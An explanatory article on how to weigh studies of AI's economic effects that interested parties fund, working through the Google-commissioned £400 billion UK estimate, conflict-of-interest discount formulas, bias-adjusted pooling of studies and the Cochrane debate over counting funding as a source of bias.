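# How to weigh AI impact studies that come from interested parties

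## Who pays for studies of AI's effects, and how interests enter results

Governments, investors and voters judge artificial intelligence (AI) partly by studies of its effects on jobs, economic growth, the creative industries and safety. Interested parties fund or write many of these studies. An interested party is a person or organization whose money, career, reputation or cause stands to gain or lose from a study's conclusions. Examples include AI companies, a publishers' association that wants stricter copyright law, a charity that campaigns against automation, and an economist who has built a career on one theory. Much of their work is sound, and often nobody else has the data or the motive to do it, so readers need a way to weigh it.

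For example, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) states that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. The sentence names no source, but its footnote leads to a report that Public First, a policy consultancy, wrote for Google. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the plan at ministers' request, and they published it on 13 January 2025. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, endorsed it the same day in the government's formal response.

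Google commissioned Public First's *Google’s Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), and the head of Google's UK business wrote the foreword. The report also lists what Google would like from government, including a national skills service, more public research spending and a publicly backed computing cloud for researchers. To estimate AI's effect, Public First used a large language model to rate how likely AI was to halve the time needed for each of about 17,000 work tasks from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. It weighted the tasks by their importance to each occupation, combined the results using US employment and pay, and converted them to British occupations. It assumed that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years to arrive. The estimate leaves out the impact on some jobs and businesses, as HRreview pointed out in *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report*.

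*Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*, a UK government press release from October 2025, repeated the £400 billion figure and credited it to the Action Plan without mentioning the report behind it. Three months later, a Google Cloud executive cited "over £400 billion in growth by 2030" in another government release, *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*. The main text of that release used a different figure, up to £140 billion a year.

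It is unclear what the £400 billion measures. Public First equated it with growth of 2.6% a year. Over six years, in an economy of about £2.5 trillion, that comes to a little over £400 billion, so the figure seems to mean how much larger the economy would be in 2030. But Stanton (2025), from the same consultancy, wrote in *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* of £400 billion in "annual economic growth", which taken literally would mean adding that much every year. Government Transformation's *Government launches 'AI Opportunities Action Plan'* quoted an International Monetary Fund estimate of up to £47 billion a year, about an eighth of £400 billion. If each year's £47 billion comes on top of the last, the total after five years is about £235 billion, and the £400 billion is less than twice as large. The estimate in KPMG's *Productivity boost from Generative AI could add £31 billion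 of GDP* (2023) was far lower, although KPMG sells advice on AI and so has its own reasons to promote the technology. Funding therefore cannot fully explain these differences.

None of this makes the £400 billion figure wrong, but the analyst has to decide on a discount, which is how much less weight to give a study because of who is behind it.

### Who produces the evidence

AI firms' own research teams have the closest view of the subject because they can see how customers use the products. But according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), technology companies generally bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements, require approval before publication, and have no obligation to share what they find. Academics who want the same data must ask the companies for it. A professor whose next paper depends on a company's usage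 logs has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even without receiving money from it.

The studies that consultancies sell are mostly commissioned, meaning that a party with a stake orders and pays for them, as it may also do with academics. Public First has produced a series of commissioned studies. Microsoft paid for one of its estimates and called the consultancy "independent" when announcing the result in *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows*. Google was still working with Public First in mid-2026, according to Google's UK head, Alessi (2026), in *Unlocking Britain’s next era of productivity*. The AI Adoption Initiative commissioned Oxford Economics' *The economics of sovereign AI* (2026), which was intended for policymakers. A consultancy may have little stake in whether AI succeeds, but it wants repeat business from its clients.

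Rights holders and workers also have organisations that promote their interests. The News Media Association, the trade body for British news publishers, promoted a review by the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum in *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law* (2026). The review criticised three economic reports, one of them by Public First and Microsoft. Mike Clancy, who leads the trade union Prospect, used the January 2026 government release to warn of AI-related cuts to junior and graduate jobs. Prospect's members include technology workers, so the union has a direct stake in that forecast.

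Philanthropies have less money at stake. The Nuffield Foundation funds the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works for a fair distribution of AI's benefits. Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* reported that the institute criticised research on AI in public services for industry influence and selective use of positive findings. Eichler (2026) reported its warning that a single productivity estimate can drive decisions worth billions of pounds. The institute has no product to sell, but it does have a cause, and it would have less to do if research found that the benefits were already spreading fairly.

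Public bodies have a stake in the results too. Statistical offices such as Britain's Office for National Statistics, which count jobs and survey firms, gain little from any particular answer, but ministers do. In Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's Imogen Parker traced public spending plans to the government's own estimates of AI savings, which run as high as £45 billion a year. Influence's *June AI policy update* (2026) reported that the Treasury and the science department have since launched an AI Economics Institute to assess AI's effect on productivity, labour markets and growth. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* announced that the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson would lead an institute of this kind, and also promised to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7.

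*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Large technology companies funded 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The yearly share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. In language processing, the field that produced chatbots, the 2018–2022 share was 11%. These shares are lower bounds because authors do not always name their funders, and counts based on authors' employers are higher. Most of these papers are about how to build AI systems. For papers on the ethics and social effects of AI, Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier count, which found that 59% of those in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

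### Conflict of interest and four kinds of involvement

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a researcher's other stakes could sway professional judgment, whether or not they do, so the term does not imply misconduct. In a talk included in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), Adrian Hernandez, a medical researcher at Duke University, said that having an interest does not by itself create a conflict. For example, a researcher who owns shares in an AI company has an interest, which becomes a conflict when she studies whether that company's product works. Hernandez also said that disclosing an interest is not enough to deal with a conflict; someone must assess it, manage it and enforce the arrangement. He added that intellectual interests can influence a study's design and reporting, which means academics with a theory to defend can also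 have conflicts.

"Industry-funded" covers several kinds of involvement that an analyst should separate. The funder usually picks the question and decides whether to offer another contract. The researchers make the many small choices within the study, and whoever holds the data decides who else can check the results. A party with a right of review can ask for changes before publication, and some contracts let it delay or stop publication. A company can have some of these powers without the others. It may pay for a study and see it only when everyone else does, or pay nothing and still control the data.

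Google paid for the report containing the £400 billion estimate, and Public First wrote it after polling more than 4,000 members of the public and 1,000 business leaders. The consultancy states in its disclaimer that Google supplied no additional data and does not endorse any of the estimates, but it does not say whether Google had a right to review the report. The disclaimer seems at odds with the foreword, where Google's UK head presents the £400 billion as "not just a big number" but "an untapped potential".

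### Where interest can enter

A study involves a series of choices, from the first idea to the headline, and a stake in the result can bias any of them. The examples here are invented.

1. The question. Whoever sets it limits what can come out. An AI firm asks how many hours its assistant saves on drafting, and does not ask how many hours staff spend checking the drafts.
2. The comparison. A vendor tests its support chatbot against a phone line with a forty-minute queue, when a well-staffed phone line was also available.
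3. The assumptions. Forecasts need numbers that nobody has yet observed. A musicians' body assumes that every stream of an AI-made song costs a human musician one stream.
4. The measure. Task exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that researchers judge AI able to do; it does not measure jobs lost. A union adds up all the jobs with high task exposure and reports the total as jobs that will disappear.
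5. What gets out. Selective publication means releasing the results that suit the holder and keeping back the rest. A firm runs six pilots and releases the two that went well.
6. The wording. Spin means conclusions more favourable than the study's own results support. A trial finds a 2% gain that could easily be chance, and the summary announces that AI "transforms" productivity.
7. The choice of whom to fund. Industrial selection means shifting a field by funding researchers whose honest methods already give welcome results. A foundation worried about unemployment gives its grants to economists whose models have always predicted heavy job losses, then leaves them entirely alone.

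Assumptions deserve the closest look in economic forecasts because they are multiplied together. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology*, which has a typical structure, multiplies the productivity gain per worker, task exposure, and the change in how many firms adopt AI. Raising each by a fifth, which a reviewer might not question, raises the product by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728).

The Google report has a starker example in its estimate of what Google's advertising business is worth to Britain. Public First multiplied spending on adverts by 8, assuming that each £1 of adverts returns £2, that businesses receive five unpaid search clicks for every paid one, and that an unpaid click is worth 70% as much as a paid one. So £1 of spending brings £2 from adverts and £7 from unpaid clicks (0.7 × 5 × £2), or £8 after subtracting the £1 spent. Without the unpaid clicks, the multiplier falls from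 8 to 1. The £2 figure comes from Hal Varian, who was Google's chief economist, and the 70% comes from Google. Google may have supplied no additional data, but the estimate relies heavily on its published numbers.

Nothing in the list requires fraud. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make the same point about technology research and also document company cases, some from leaked internal files. Each invented study above could report every number correctly, so checks designed to catch fabrication miss the problem. Preregistration, which means publishing a study's questions and planned analysis before the results are known, helps with some of the seven by making it harder to switch measures after seeing the data. It does less about the choice of question or comparison, and a company that can try out designs in private may preregister only the one it already expects to work.

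### Why more data does not help

A study's result can be wrong because of random error or bias. Random error arises because a different sample of workers would have given a slightly different answer, and it is as likely to make the result too high as too low. Bias shifts the result in the same direction whichever workers are sampled.

Suppose an AI tool saves the average worker 5% of their time, but a firm surveys only the people who chose to keep using it, who save 8% on average. Savings vary from person to person with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 percentage points. The typical random error of the survey's average is 20 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With 100 respondents that is 2 points, and the 95% margin of error gives a range of about 4% to 12%, which includes the true 5%. With 10,000 respondents it is 0.2 points, and the range narrows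 to 7.6% to 8.4%, which appears to rule out the true value because the average is still 3 points too high. In general, the expected squared error is the bias squared, which more respondents don't reduce, plus the variance divided by the sample size. That is 9 + 4 = 13 for the small survey and 9 + 0.04 = 9.04 for the large one.

Pooling many studies has the same limit if they all lean one way, but researchers can use a large pool to estimate the lean. A sponsor effect is the measured difference between the results of studies paid for by an interested party and those of comparable studies that were not. Researchers often express it as a risk ratio, which is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by its rate in another, so 1 means no difference. If 60% of sponsored studies and 40% of the others favoured a product, the risk ratio would be 1.5. Researchers have measured such effects in drug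 trials, but forecasts about AI are harder to compare because few of them share a measure. An analyst can still watch for a finding against interest, a result that hurts the party that produced or paid for it. If an AI firm reports that its own assistant slowed workers down, the firm's stake is unlikely to explain the result.

Analysts disagree about how to treat studies from interested parties. Some would discount a study according to who paid for it, either before or while examining its methods. Others would ignore the funder and judge only the method, because the source of the money doesn't change whether a design is sound. A third group would have parties with opposed interests, such as AI firms and rights holders, look for errors in one another's numbers. The strictest would exclude studies from interested parties and leave the research to people with no stake in the answer.

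## The case for discounting a study by who paid for it

People who discount a study because of its funder argue that readers can't see which alternatives the researchers tried and dropped. A finished study contains one question, one set of data, one list of assumptions and one result, but the researchers may have tried several of each. If the funder or data supplier preferred some of those choices to others, its identity is evidence about what was left out. A reader may therefore find no fault in a study and still have good reason to trust it less.

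*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange from Uber's leaked internal messages. An academic who had finished a commissioned study for the company asked for its data again, for an independent, unpaid study. Executives worried that they would "lose editorial control". A senior colleague replied that the risk was low, because they could work with the academic on the framing and "we also decide what data we share with him". A reader of such a study would see no payment to object to and could not learn which data the company had held back.

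Choices like these can matter a great deal. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, observed 158 researchers in 71 teams who used the same data to study whether immigration affects public support for social programs. According to an earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, the teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau also reported that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced that pattern to a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it. After the correction, the link was no longer statistically significant. The experiment is good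 evidence that honest analysts can reach very different results from the same data, but poor evidence that their preferences steer those results.

### A formula for the discount

Barrios and colleagues built their model on a formula from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. It applies to yes-or-no claims, such as "this assistant raises output", and gives the probability that a claim is true once a study has reported a finding, meaning a result that passes the usual test of statistical significance. The formula needs four numbers:

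- the prior, π, which is the probability that the claim was true before anyone ran the study;
- the power, w, which is the chance that a fair study detects a true effect;
- the significance level, α, which is the chance that a fair study reports an effect that does not exist;
- the bias, u, which is the share of analyses that should have come up empty but that researchers report as findings anyway.

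Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 300 are true (π = 0.3), with a power of 0.8 and a significance level of 0.05. Fair studies confirm 240 of the true claims and 35 of the 700 false ones, so a finding has an 87% chance of being true. Now suppose 30% of the negative results become findings (u = 0.3). That adds 18 of the 60 true claims that the fair studies missed and about 200 of the 665 false claims that they rightly rejected. Only 258 of the roughly 493 findings are then true, so the probability falls to 52%.

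In symbols, the probability without bias (P) and with it (Q) are

P = wπ / [wπ + α(1 − π)]

Q = w′π / [w′π + α′(1 − π)], where w′ = w + (1 − w)u and α′ = α + (1 − α)u

and the discount is one minus their ratio, 1 − Q/P. Here it is 1 − 0.52/0.87, or 40%.

That percentage is easy to misread because Barrios and colleagues measure a paper's value by the factor by which it multiplies the prior. On that measure, even an uninformative paper, which leaves the probability at 30%, keeps about a third of the value of a fair one (0.30/0.87). It may be more natural to measure the change in the reader's probability. The fair study raises it by 57 points and the biased one by 22, a loss of 61%.

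Readers don't start from P, however. Someone who knows that many papers have authors with conflicts of interest will already hold back a little trust from all of them. If a share λ of papers is conflicted, trust before any disclosure is λQ + (1 − λ)P. With λ = 0.39 that is 0.74, and learning of a conflict takes it down to 0.52, a drop of 29%. An observed drop in trust, r, therefore understates the discount, which is

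discount = r / [1 − λ(1 − r)]

Hidden conflicts of interest also harm independent researchers, because readers who cannot tell which papers are independent trust all of them less.

The formula gives a reason not to discount findings that go against a company's interest. Suppose a company withholds half of the results that would hurt it, which Ioannidis called reverse bias. If it withholds true and false results equally often, it publishes 120 of the 240 true findings and 17 or 18 of the 35 false ones, and the share that is true stays at 87%. The bad results it publishes therefore need no discount for its interest, but a reader can no longer take an absence of bad results as a sign that there were none.

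Money is only one source of bias. Ioannidis also listed belief in a theory, commitment to one's own earlier findings and the need to publish for promotion. On this view, readers should discount studies from campaign groups, trade unions and academics as well as those from AI firms.

### What readers do when they learn of a conflict

To measure the loss of trust, Barrios and colleagues surveyed 2,526 people in autumn 2023: 469 economists from selective research networks, 777 other academic economists, and 1,280 American adults from a representative panel. Each respondent read nine short descriptions of results and rated how far they believed them. They then read a randomly chosen disclosure, usually about the author, and said how it changed their trust. The researchers told them that the articles had appeared in reputable peer-reviewed journals. The team converted the verbal answers into percentages: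 "somewhat undermines my trust" became a 20% drop, "seriously" a 50% drop, and complete distrust a 100% drop. These percentages are a judgement. When the team asked GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI language model, to assign them, it chose 50% and 75% for the two milder answers, which would have made every drop larger.

The average drop in trust was 28%. To turn that into a discount, the team needed λ, the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted. They estimated it by coding the disclosures of 551 papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2019 to 2023. About 39% had at least one potential conflict, most often the use of data that outsiders could not freely obtain. With these figures, the formula gives an average discount of 39%, which equals λ only by coincidence. The count of conflicts is broad and includes access to restricted government data, such as the US Census Bureau's.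 If readers expected only 4% of papers to be conflicted, the same drop in trust would imply a discount of 29%.

| Disclosure | Drop in trust | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant from an interested company | 34% | 35% |
| Consulting fee from an interested company | 40% | 41% |
| Expert witness for a private company, paid $400,000 | 36% | 37% |
| Expert witness for the US Department of Justice, paid $400,000 | 21% | 22% |
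| Author seeking a seat on a company board | 42% | 47% |
| Company supplied its private data | 20% | 24% |
| Company supplied the data and could review the paper | 52% | 58% |
| Author had written a book on the same side | 12% | 13% |

The discounts in the table are close to the drops because the team used a separate, usually much lower, λ for each kind of conflict. The 58% discount looks slightly high because it is based on a λ of 23%. The same working paper finds explicit review rights in only 4.5% of articles, which would make the discount 53%.

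Whether a researcher was paid affected trust much more than the amount did. A $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee cut it by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this fits motivated reasoning, in which researchers talk themselves into welcome conclusions, better than it fits researchers selling their results. Another possible explanation is that each respondent saw only one amount and had nothing to compare it with.

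Control over data mattered most. When respondents were given a description of research on ride-sharing, their trust rose by 4% if the data came from public records and fell by 20% if the company had supplied them. The fall was 27% if the result suited the company and 13% if it did not, so respondents gave some credit for a finding against the company's interest, though less than the formula would. For a study of a credit card company's practices, trust fell by 52% if the company could review the paper and control which findings were published, and rose by 12% if the company had waived that right. (A later passage of the working paper gives 17%, but the three groups' answers average to 12%.) On this evidence, the most important missing fact about Public First's report for Google is whether Google had a right of review.

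Specialists were more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own field. Trust in a paper on trading strategies fell by 15% among finance economists and by 36% among specialists in industrial organisation, the study of markets and competition, when its author had taken $1 million in consulting fees. Trust in a paper on supermarket mergers fell by 39% among finance economists and by 23% among industrial organisation specialists when its author had earned $400,000 as a company's expert witness. Barrios and colleagues considered whether insiders reacted less because they already expected more conflicts in their own field. But insiders had trusted the results at least as much as outsiders before the disclosure, which points to leniency. AI researchers would probably suggest only a small discount for AI companies' research.

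### Whether readers are right

All of this measures what people believe about conflicted research, not how biased that research is. The survey may not even measure belief very well, because respondents knew it was about conflicts of interest and rated the same result before and after reading the disclosure, which probably encouraged them to lower their scores.

Experiments that hide their purpose have found much less. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each of an industry-funded drug trial, without telling them that several versions existed. On a scale from 0 to 10, naming the funder raised confidence in the conclusions by 0.2, and listing the authors' conflicts as well lowered it by 0.4. Both differences could easily be due to chance, although the experiment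 was only large enough to detect big effects. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, also found no significant effect of disclosure on credibility. The psychiatrists trusted summaries with positive results less than those with negative ones (4.29 against 5.10), whether or not the summary mentioned industry funding, so they seem to have reacted to the results rather than the funder.

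Barrios and colleagues have planned a version of their survey that avoids the before-and-after problem. Each of 20,878 Americans would see a single description, with or without a disclosure, and the researchers would compare the groups. The plan is in a January 2026 addendum to the survey's public registration, *Norms and Practices in the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest* (AEA RCT Registry, 2023).

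They answer the larger objection by arguing that perception matters in itself, because research that people distrust will not change policy or behaviour. They also ran four checks on whether the distrust is warranted, but only two of these are relevant to actual bias.

As a check, the team reviewed other literatures. Across 53 medical articles, the odds of a result that favoured the sponsor were 1.39 times as high in industry-funded studies, and the two economics papers the team found also leaned towards the funder. The medical figure supports a smaller discount than the survey's. In the worked example, 27.5% of fair studies report a finding. Multiplying the odds by 1.39 raises that to 34.5%, which implies a u of about 0.10 and a discount of 18%. Studies of whether drugs are worth their price are probably the closest medical parallel to AI forecasts, since both depend on modelling assumptions.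 Their odds ratio was 2.09, which implies a u of 0.23 and a discount of 34%. Readers' 39% discount is about twice what the pooled medical evidence supports, but close to right for studies that leave researchers a lot of freedom.

In another check, the team put figures from research on central banks' bond-buying into the formula, which predicted a 16% drop in trust. The survey had recorded 14.5% for its nearest equivalent, a former expert witness for the government. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the drop in trust depends on the share of papers that are conflicted as well as on the bias, and the calculation assumed a share of 60% while the survey's figure for such witnesses was 4%. A fairer comparison is between the discounts, which were 33% in the calculation and between 9% and 22% for the witness. The team's value of 0.5 for u also looks too low, because every conflicted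 paper in the bond-buying research reported an effect, against half of the others. On Ioannidis's definition, that makes u equal to 1 and the discount 47%.

The remaining checks also measure readers' reactions. When the team gave GPT-4 Omni the survey questions, it responded much as the economists had, but a model that learned from human writing may just reproduce human suspicion. Earlier research by Leuz and colleagues found that a service that recommends articles to family doctors was 7% to 16.5% less likely to pick an article that disclosed industry ties. Barrios and colleagues think these figures are too low, partly because the people who choose the articles may not want to offend influential authors.

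The answer depends mostly on the value an analyst picks for u. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that even Ioannidis's "minimal" bias of 10% removes most of a study's weight as evidence. In the worked example, a fair study is 16 times as likely to report a finding when the claim is true as when it is false (0.8/0.05). With u at 0.1 that falls to 5.7 times, and with u at 0.3 to 2.6. Stronger results help little. With u at 0.3, lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the chance that the finding is true from 52% to 55%, and even a study with no random error would reach only 59%.

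Ioannidis (2007) defended this ceiling in a reply as a useful feature of the model. The ceiling is reasonable when the bias lies in the question or the comparison, because more data will not fix either. It makes less sense for bias in the analysis, which can push a borderline result over the threshold much more easily than it can produce an overwhelming result from nothing. So u should shrink as results get stronger, and using a single u for every sponsored study discounts the strongest results too heavily.

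In an article for the website ProMarket, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues nevertheless asked literature reviews, courts and promotion committees to discount conflicted papers explicitly, and offered their figures as an initial estimate. They did not recommend a ban on industry ties, whose benefits they had not studied. They also disclosed interests of their own, including that Luigi Zingales, one of the six, advises a financial startup. Zingales has argued since 2013 that interest groups can capture economists, so a paper showing that readers share this worry has what the survey calls an academic conflict, for which the paper's own table gives a discount of about 13%.

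### Correcting an estimate

A 39% discount lowers belief in a yes-or-no claim, so it can't be used to cut Public First's estimate from £400 billion to £244 billion. Most studies of AI's effects estimate a quantity, and correcting a biased estimate requires knowing the direction and size of the bias. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) sets out a method for making this correction when pooling several studies. Ordinary pooling takes an average in which each study's weight is one divided by its variance, the square of its standard error, so more precise studies count for more. Turner and colleagues subtract the bias they expect from each estimate, then add the variance of that bias, which expresses how unsure they are of its size, to the study's own variance.

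Take two invented studies of how many hours a year an AI assistant saves each worker. The vendor paid for one, which finds 40 hours with a standard error of 10. A university paid for the other, which finds 10 hours with a standard error of 15. The weights are 1/100 = 0.0100 and 1/225 = 0.0044, and the pooled estimate is

(0.0100 × 40 + 0.0044 × 10) / 0.0144 = 31 hours.

Now suppose the analyst expects the vendor's study to run 10 hours too high, with a standard deviation of 15 around that guess. The vendor's estimate becomes 30, its variance becomes 100 + 225 = 325, and its weight falls to 1/325 = 0.0031. The pooled estimate is

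(0.0031 × 30 + 0.0044 × 10) / 0.0075 = 18 hours.

Both changes matter, since subtracting the bias alone would have given 24 hours and adding the variance alone would have given 22. The 95% range also widens. It was about 14 to 47 hours and is now about −4 to 41, so the pooled evidence no longer rules out that the assistant saves no time. The added variance limits what a sponsor can gain from a bigger sample. Even if the vendor surveyed a million workers and its random error vanished, its variance would still be 225, and its study would get no more weight than the university's.

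Turner and colleagues tried the bias-adjustment method on eight studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the eight was randomised. Using a checklist of possible flaws, each of the four researchers estimated a range for every bias in every study. They made each range wide enough that they thought it twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. The adjustment almost tripled the variance of the pooled result, and the largest study lost the most weight. The estimated benefit grew slightly because some of the flaws had hidden part of the effect. Treated women's odds of developing antibodies were 0.25 times those of untreated women after the adjustment, compared with 0.28 before. Adjusting for bias can therefore raise an estimate as well as lower it, which matters for a campaign group's forecast of job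 losses or a rights holder's forecast of lost royalties. Using each researcher's judgements separately gave odds ratios between 0.25 and 0.31, so the choice of researcher made little difference on this question.

The method was designed to adjust for flaws in a study's design and for differences between the patients studied and those who would get the treatment. It does not cover selective publication. Extending it to funders risks double counting. A sponsor's influence often works through visible flaws, such as a weak comparison, so an analyst who discounts a study for the weak comparison and again for the sponsor may be removing the same bias twice. Turner and colleagues also warn assessors not to let a study's result influence their estimate of its bias. An analyst who decides how far to discount an AI firm's study after seeing how favorable its results are breaks that rule.

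The analyst still needs a figure for the expected bias. Rhodes, Turner and colleagues, in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, set out to combine experts' judgements of each trial with the average biases measured across large collections of past trials. Nobody has a comparable collection for studies of AI's effects, so for now an analyst must borrow a figure from another field or rely on judgement, and then check how much the choice matters. In the invented example, raising the expected bias from 5 hours to 20 lowers the pooled estimate from 20 hours to 14. Leaving the bias out has a larger effect, giving 31 hours, and amounts to assuming that the bias is exactly zero.

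## The case for judging the method and ignoring the funder

A claim is not false just because a company paid someone to make it. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. People who would ignore the funder accept that interests can bias research, but they argue that a funder can change a result only by changing the study or what gets published. A reader who can examine both fully learns nothing more about the result from knowing who funded it.

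In the discount formula, the funder's name is a clue to u, the bias term. A reader who can compare the paper with its preregistered plan and rerun the analysis doesn't need the clue. Statisticians would say that the method "screens off" the funder:

P(claim is true | result, method, funder) = P(claim is true | result, method)

where the vertical bar means "given". The equation holds only if "method" covers every route by which the funder could have acted, and most of the disagreement is about how often it does.

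Checking a study's method sometimes shows how much its result depends on one assumption. Public First's multiplier for Google's advertising falls from 8 to 1 without the unpaid clicks, as anyone who follows the arithmetic can find. A reader who knew only that Google had paid for the figure would not know how much to discount it. Discounting studies for their funding may also discourage good work, since a company that expects suspicion regardless has less reason to pay for a randomised trial instead of a cheap survey.

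### What a funding label does to readers

By the early 1990s, leading medical journals required authors to declare their financial ties. Rothman (1993), who edited the journal *Epidemiology*, attacked such rules in *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*. The title refers to the early 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy and others accused Americans of communism, often because of whom they knew. Rothman argued that readers should judge a work on its merits, and that a declaration of interests encourages them to judge its authors instead.

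The comparison with McCarthyism is overblown, because McCarthy's targets could lose their jobs, while an author who declares a grant usually faces nothing worse than a sceptical reader. A declaration is also not an admission of bias, according to *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, an article in *The BMJ*. But Rothman's worry that readers would react to the declaration rather than the work was testable.

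Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues tested how funding disclosures affect physicians' judgement of research in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of three invented trials, which tested invented drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. Each physician saw one trial of high rigour, one of medium and one of low. The levels differed in features such as randomisation, blinding, sample size and dropout rates, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). One summary named a large drug company as the funder, one named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one named nobody. The researchers assigned funders to trials at random, so differences in the trials' quality cannot explain a difference in how physicians judged trials with different funders.

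The physicians responded to both a trial's rigour and its funder. Their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were 3.07 times as high after a high-rigour trial as after a medium-rigour one, and 0.64 times as high after a low-rigour one. Naming a drug company as the funder multiplied the odds by 0.68 compared with naming no funder, about the same reduction as going from medium to low rigour. Compared with naming the NIH, it multiplied them by 0.52. The reduction was similar at every level of rigour, so the physicians discounted even the most rigorous industry-funded trials.

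The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) reported that this result troubled Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought that rigour, not funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility. But their figures give little support to the argument about discouraging good work. A rigorous trial naming a drug company as funder still had about twice the odds of a medium one with no named funder (3.07 × 0.68 = 2.1), so a company gained a lot by running a rigorous trial.

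The experiment probably overstates how much readers react, because the physicians knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosure. The French and Dutch experiments that concealed their purpose found little or no effect.

The physicians may also have been right. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a summary cannot reveal whether a company withheld data, buried an earlier trial or hired a ghostwriter. If these practices are more common in industry research, readers should trust that research less, including the trials that look rigorous. But the article adds that a list of scandals does not show that the practices are more common there, let alone by how much. Three of the nine researchers who ran the physician study had themselves taken payments from drug companies or the industry's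 trade association. Their conclusion suits the industry, so anyone who discounts research because of its funding should discount this study a little too.

### The argument over Cochrane's checklist

Cochrane, an international network that pools trials into reviews of medical treatments, had to decide whether its reviewers should consider who sponsored a trial. They grade each trial with a standard tool, which in 2011 covered six sources of bias, such as missing patient data. Reviewers rated the risk from each as low, unclear or high. Cochrane had let them consider the sponsor under "other sources of bias" in the 2008 edition of its handbook, but told them not to in the 2011 edition.

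In 2013 Jonathan Sterne and Lisa Bero argued over whether Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool should include funding as a standard item. Both had intellectual stakes in the question. Sterne, a statistician, had helped design the tool. Bero, who studies corporate influence on research, had co-written a Cochrane review which found that sponsored drug trials favoured their sponsors' products in ways the tool's checks did not explain.

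Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, saw little evidence that drug companies' trials had worse methods or more fraud than others. Skilled staff run company trials to detailed written procedures. Sterne thought the problem was mainly the results that companies leave out, the studies they never publish and the treatments they choose for comparison. Sterne saw little sense in rating every published trial of the flu drug Tamiflu as biased, because the bias was in the pooled analysis, which almost certainly lacked the negative trials. Likewise, if a firm ran six AI pilots and released two, the average of those two could mislead even if both were flawless.

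Sterne's other main example was Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker, Merck, promoted as easier on the stomach. Merck's VIGOR trial compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx patients had fewer ulcers but five times the risk of a heart attack (95% range 1.7 to 14.5). The trial's authors suggested that naproxen was protecting the heart. The *New England Journal of Medicine* disclosed that all 13 principal authors worked for Merck or had financial ties to it. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger and an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne's lesson was that scientists had missed clear evidence that was already available. The funding disclosure, which they also had, did not help them see it.

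The Vioxx case only partly supports Sterne's argument. In 2005 the journal's editors announced that the VIGOR article had left out three heart attacks, all among Vioxx patients. The published numbers were alarming even without those heart attacks, but no reader could have discovered the omission by studying the method.

Bero argued the opposite in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should include funding source as a standard item* (2013). She wrote that funding fits the definition of bias and that the bias it produces remains after the tool's other checks. In her view, leaving funding out makes sense only if reviewers can identify every mechanism of bias, measure each one perfectly and include them all in the pooled result. Other critics answered the worry about counting the same bias twice by pointing out that reviewers do not add the ratings into one score. Their point appears in the appendix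 to *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias*, a survey of published comments on the tool.

The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Sterne wanted every Cochrane review to display conflicts of interest, and to treat them as a reason to search harder for unreported results and to question the comparison. The two sides disagreed about whether a trial that passes every check should still lose marks for its funder. Cochrane mostly sided with Sterne. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* describes the revised version, which assesses five kinds of bias and does not include funding. A separate handbook chapter, *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies*, covers how funding and authors' conflicts may affect a study's design, conduct and reporting.

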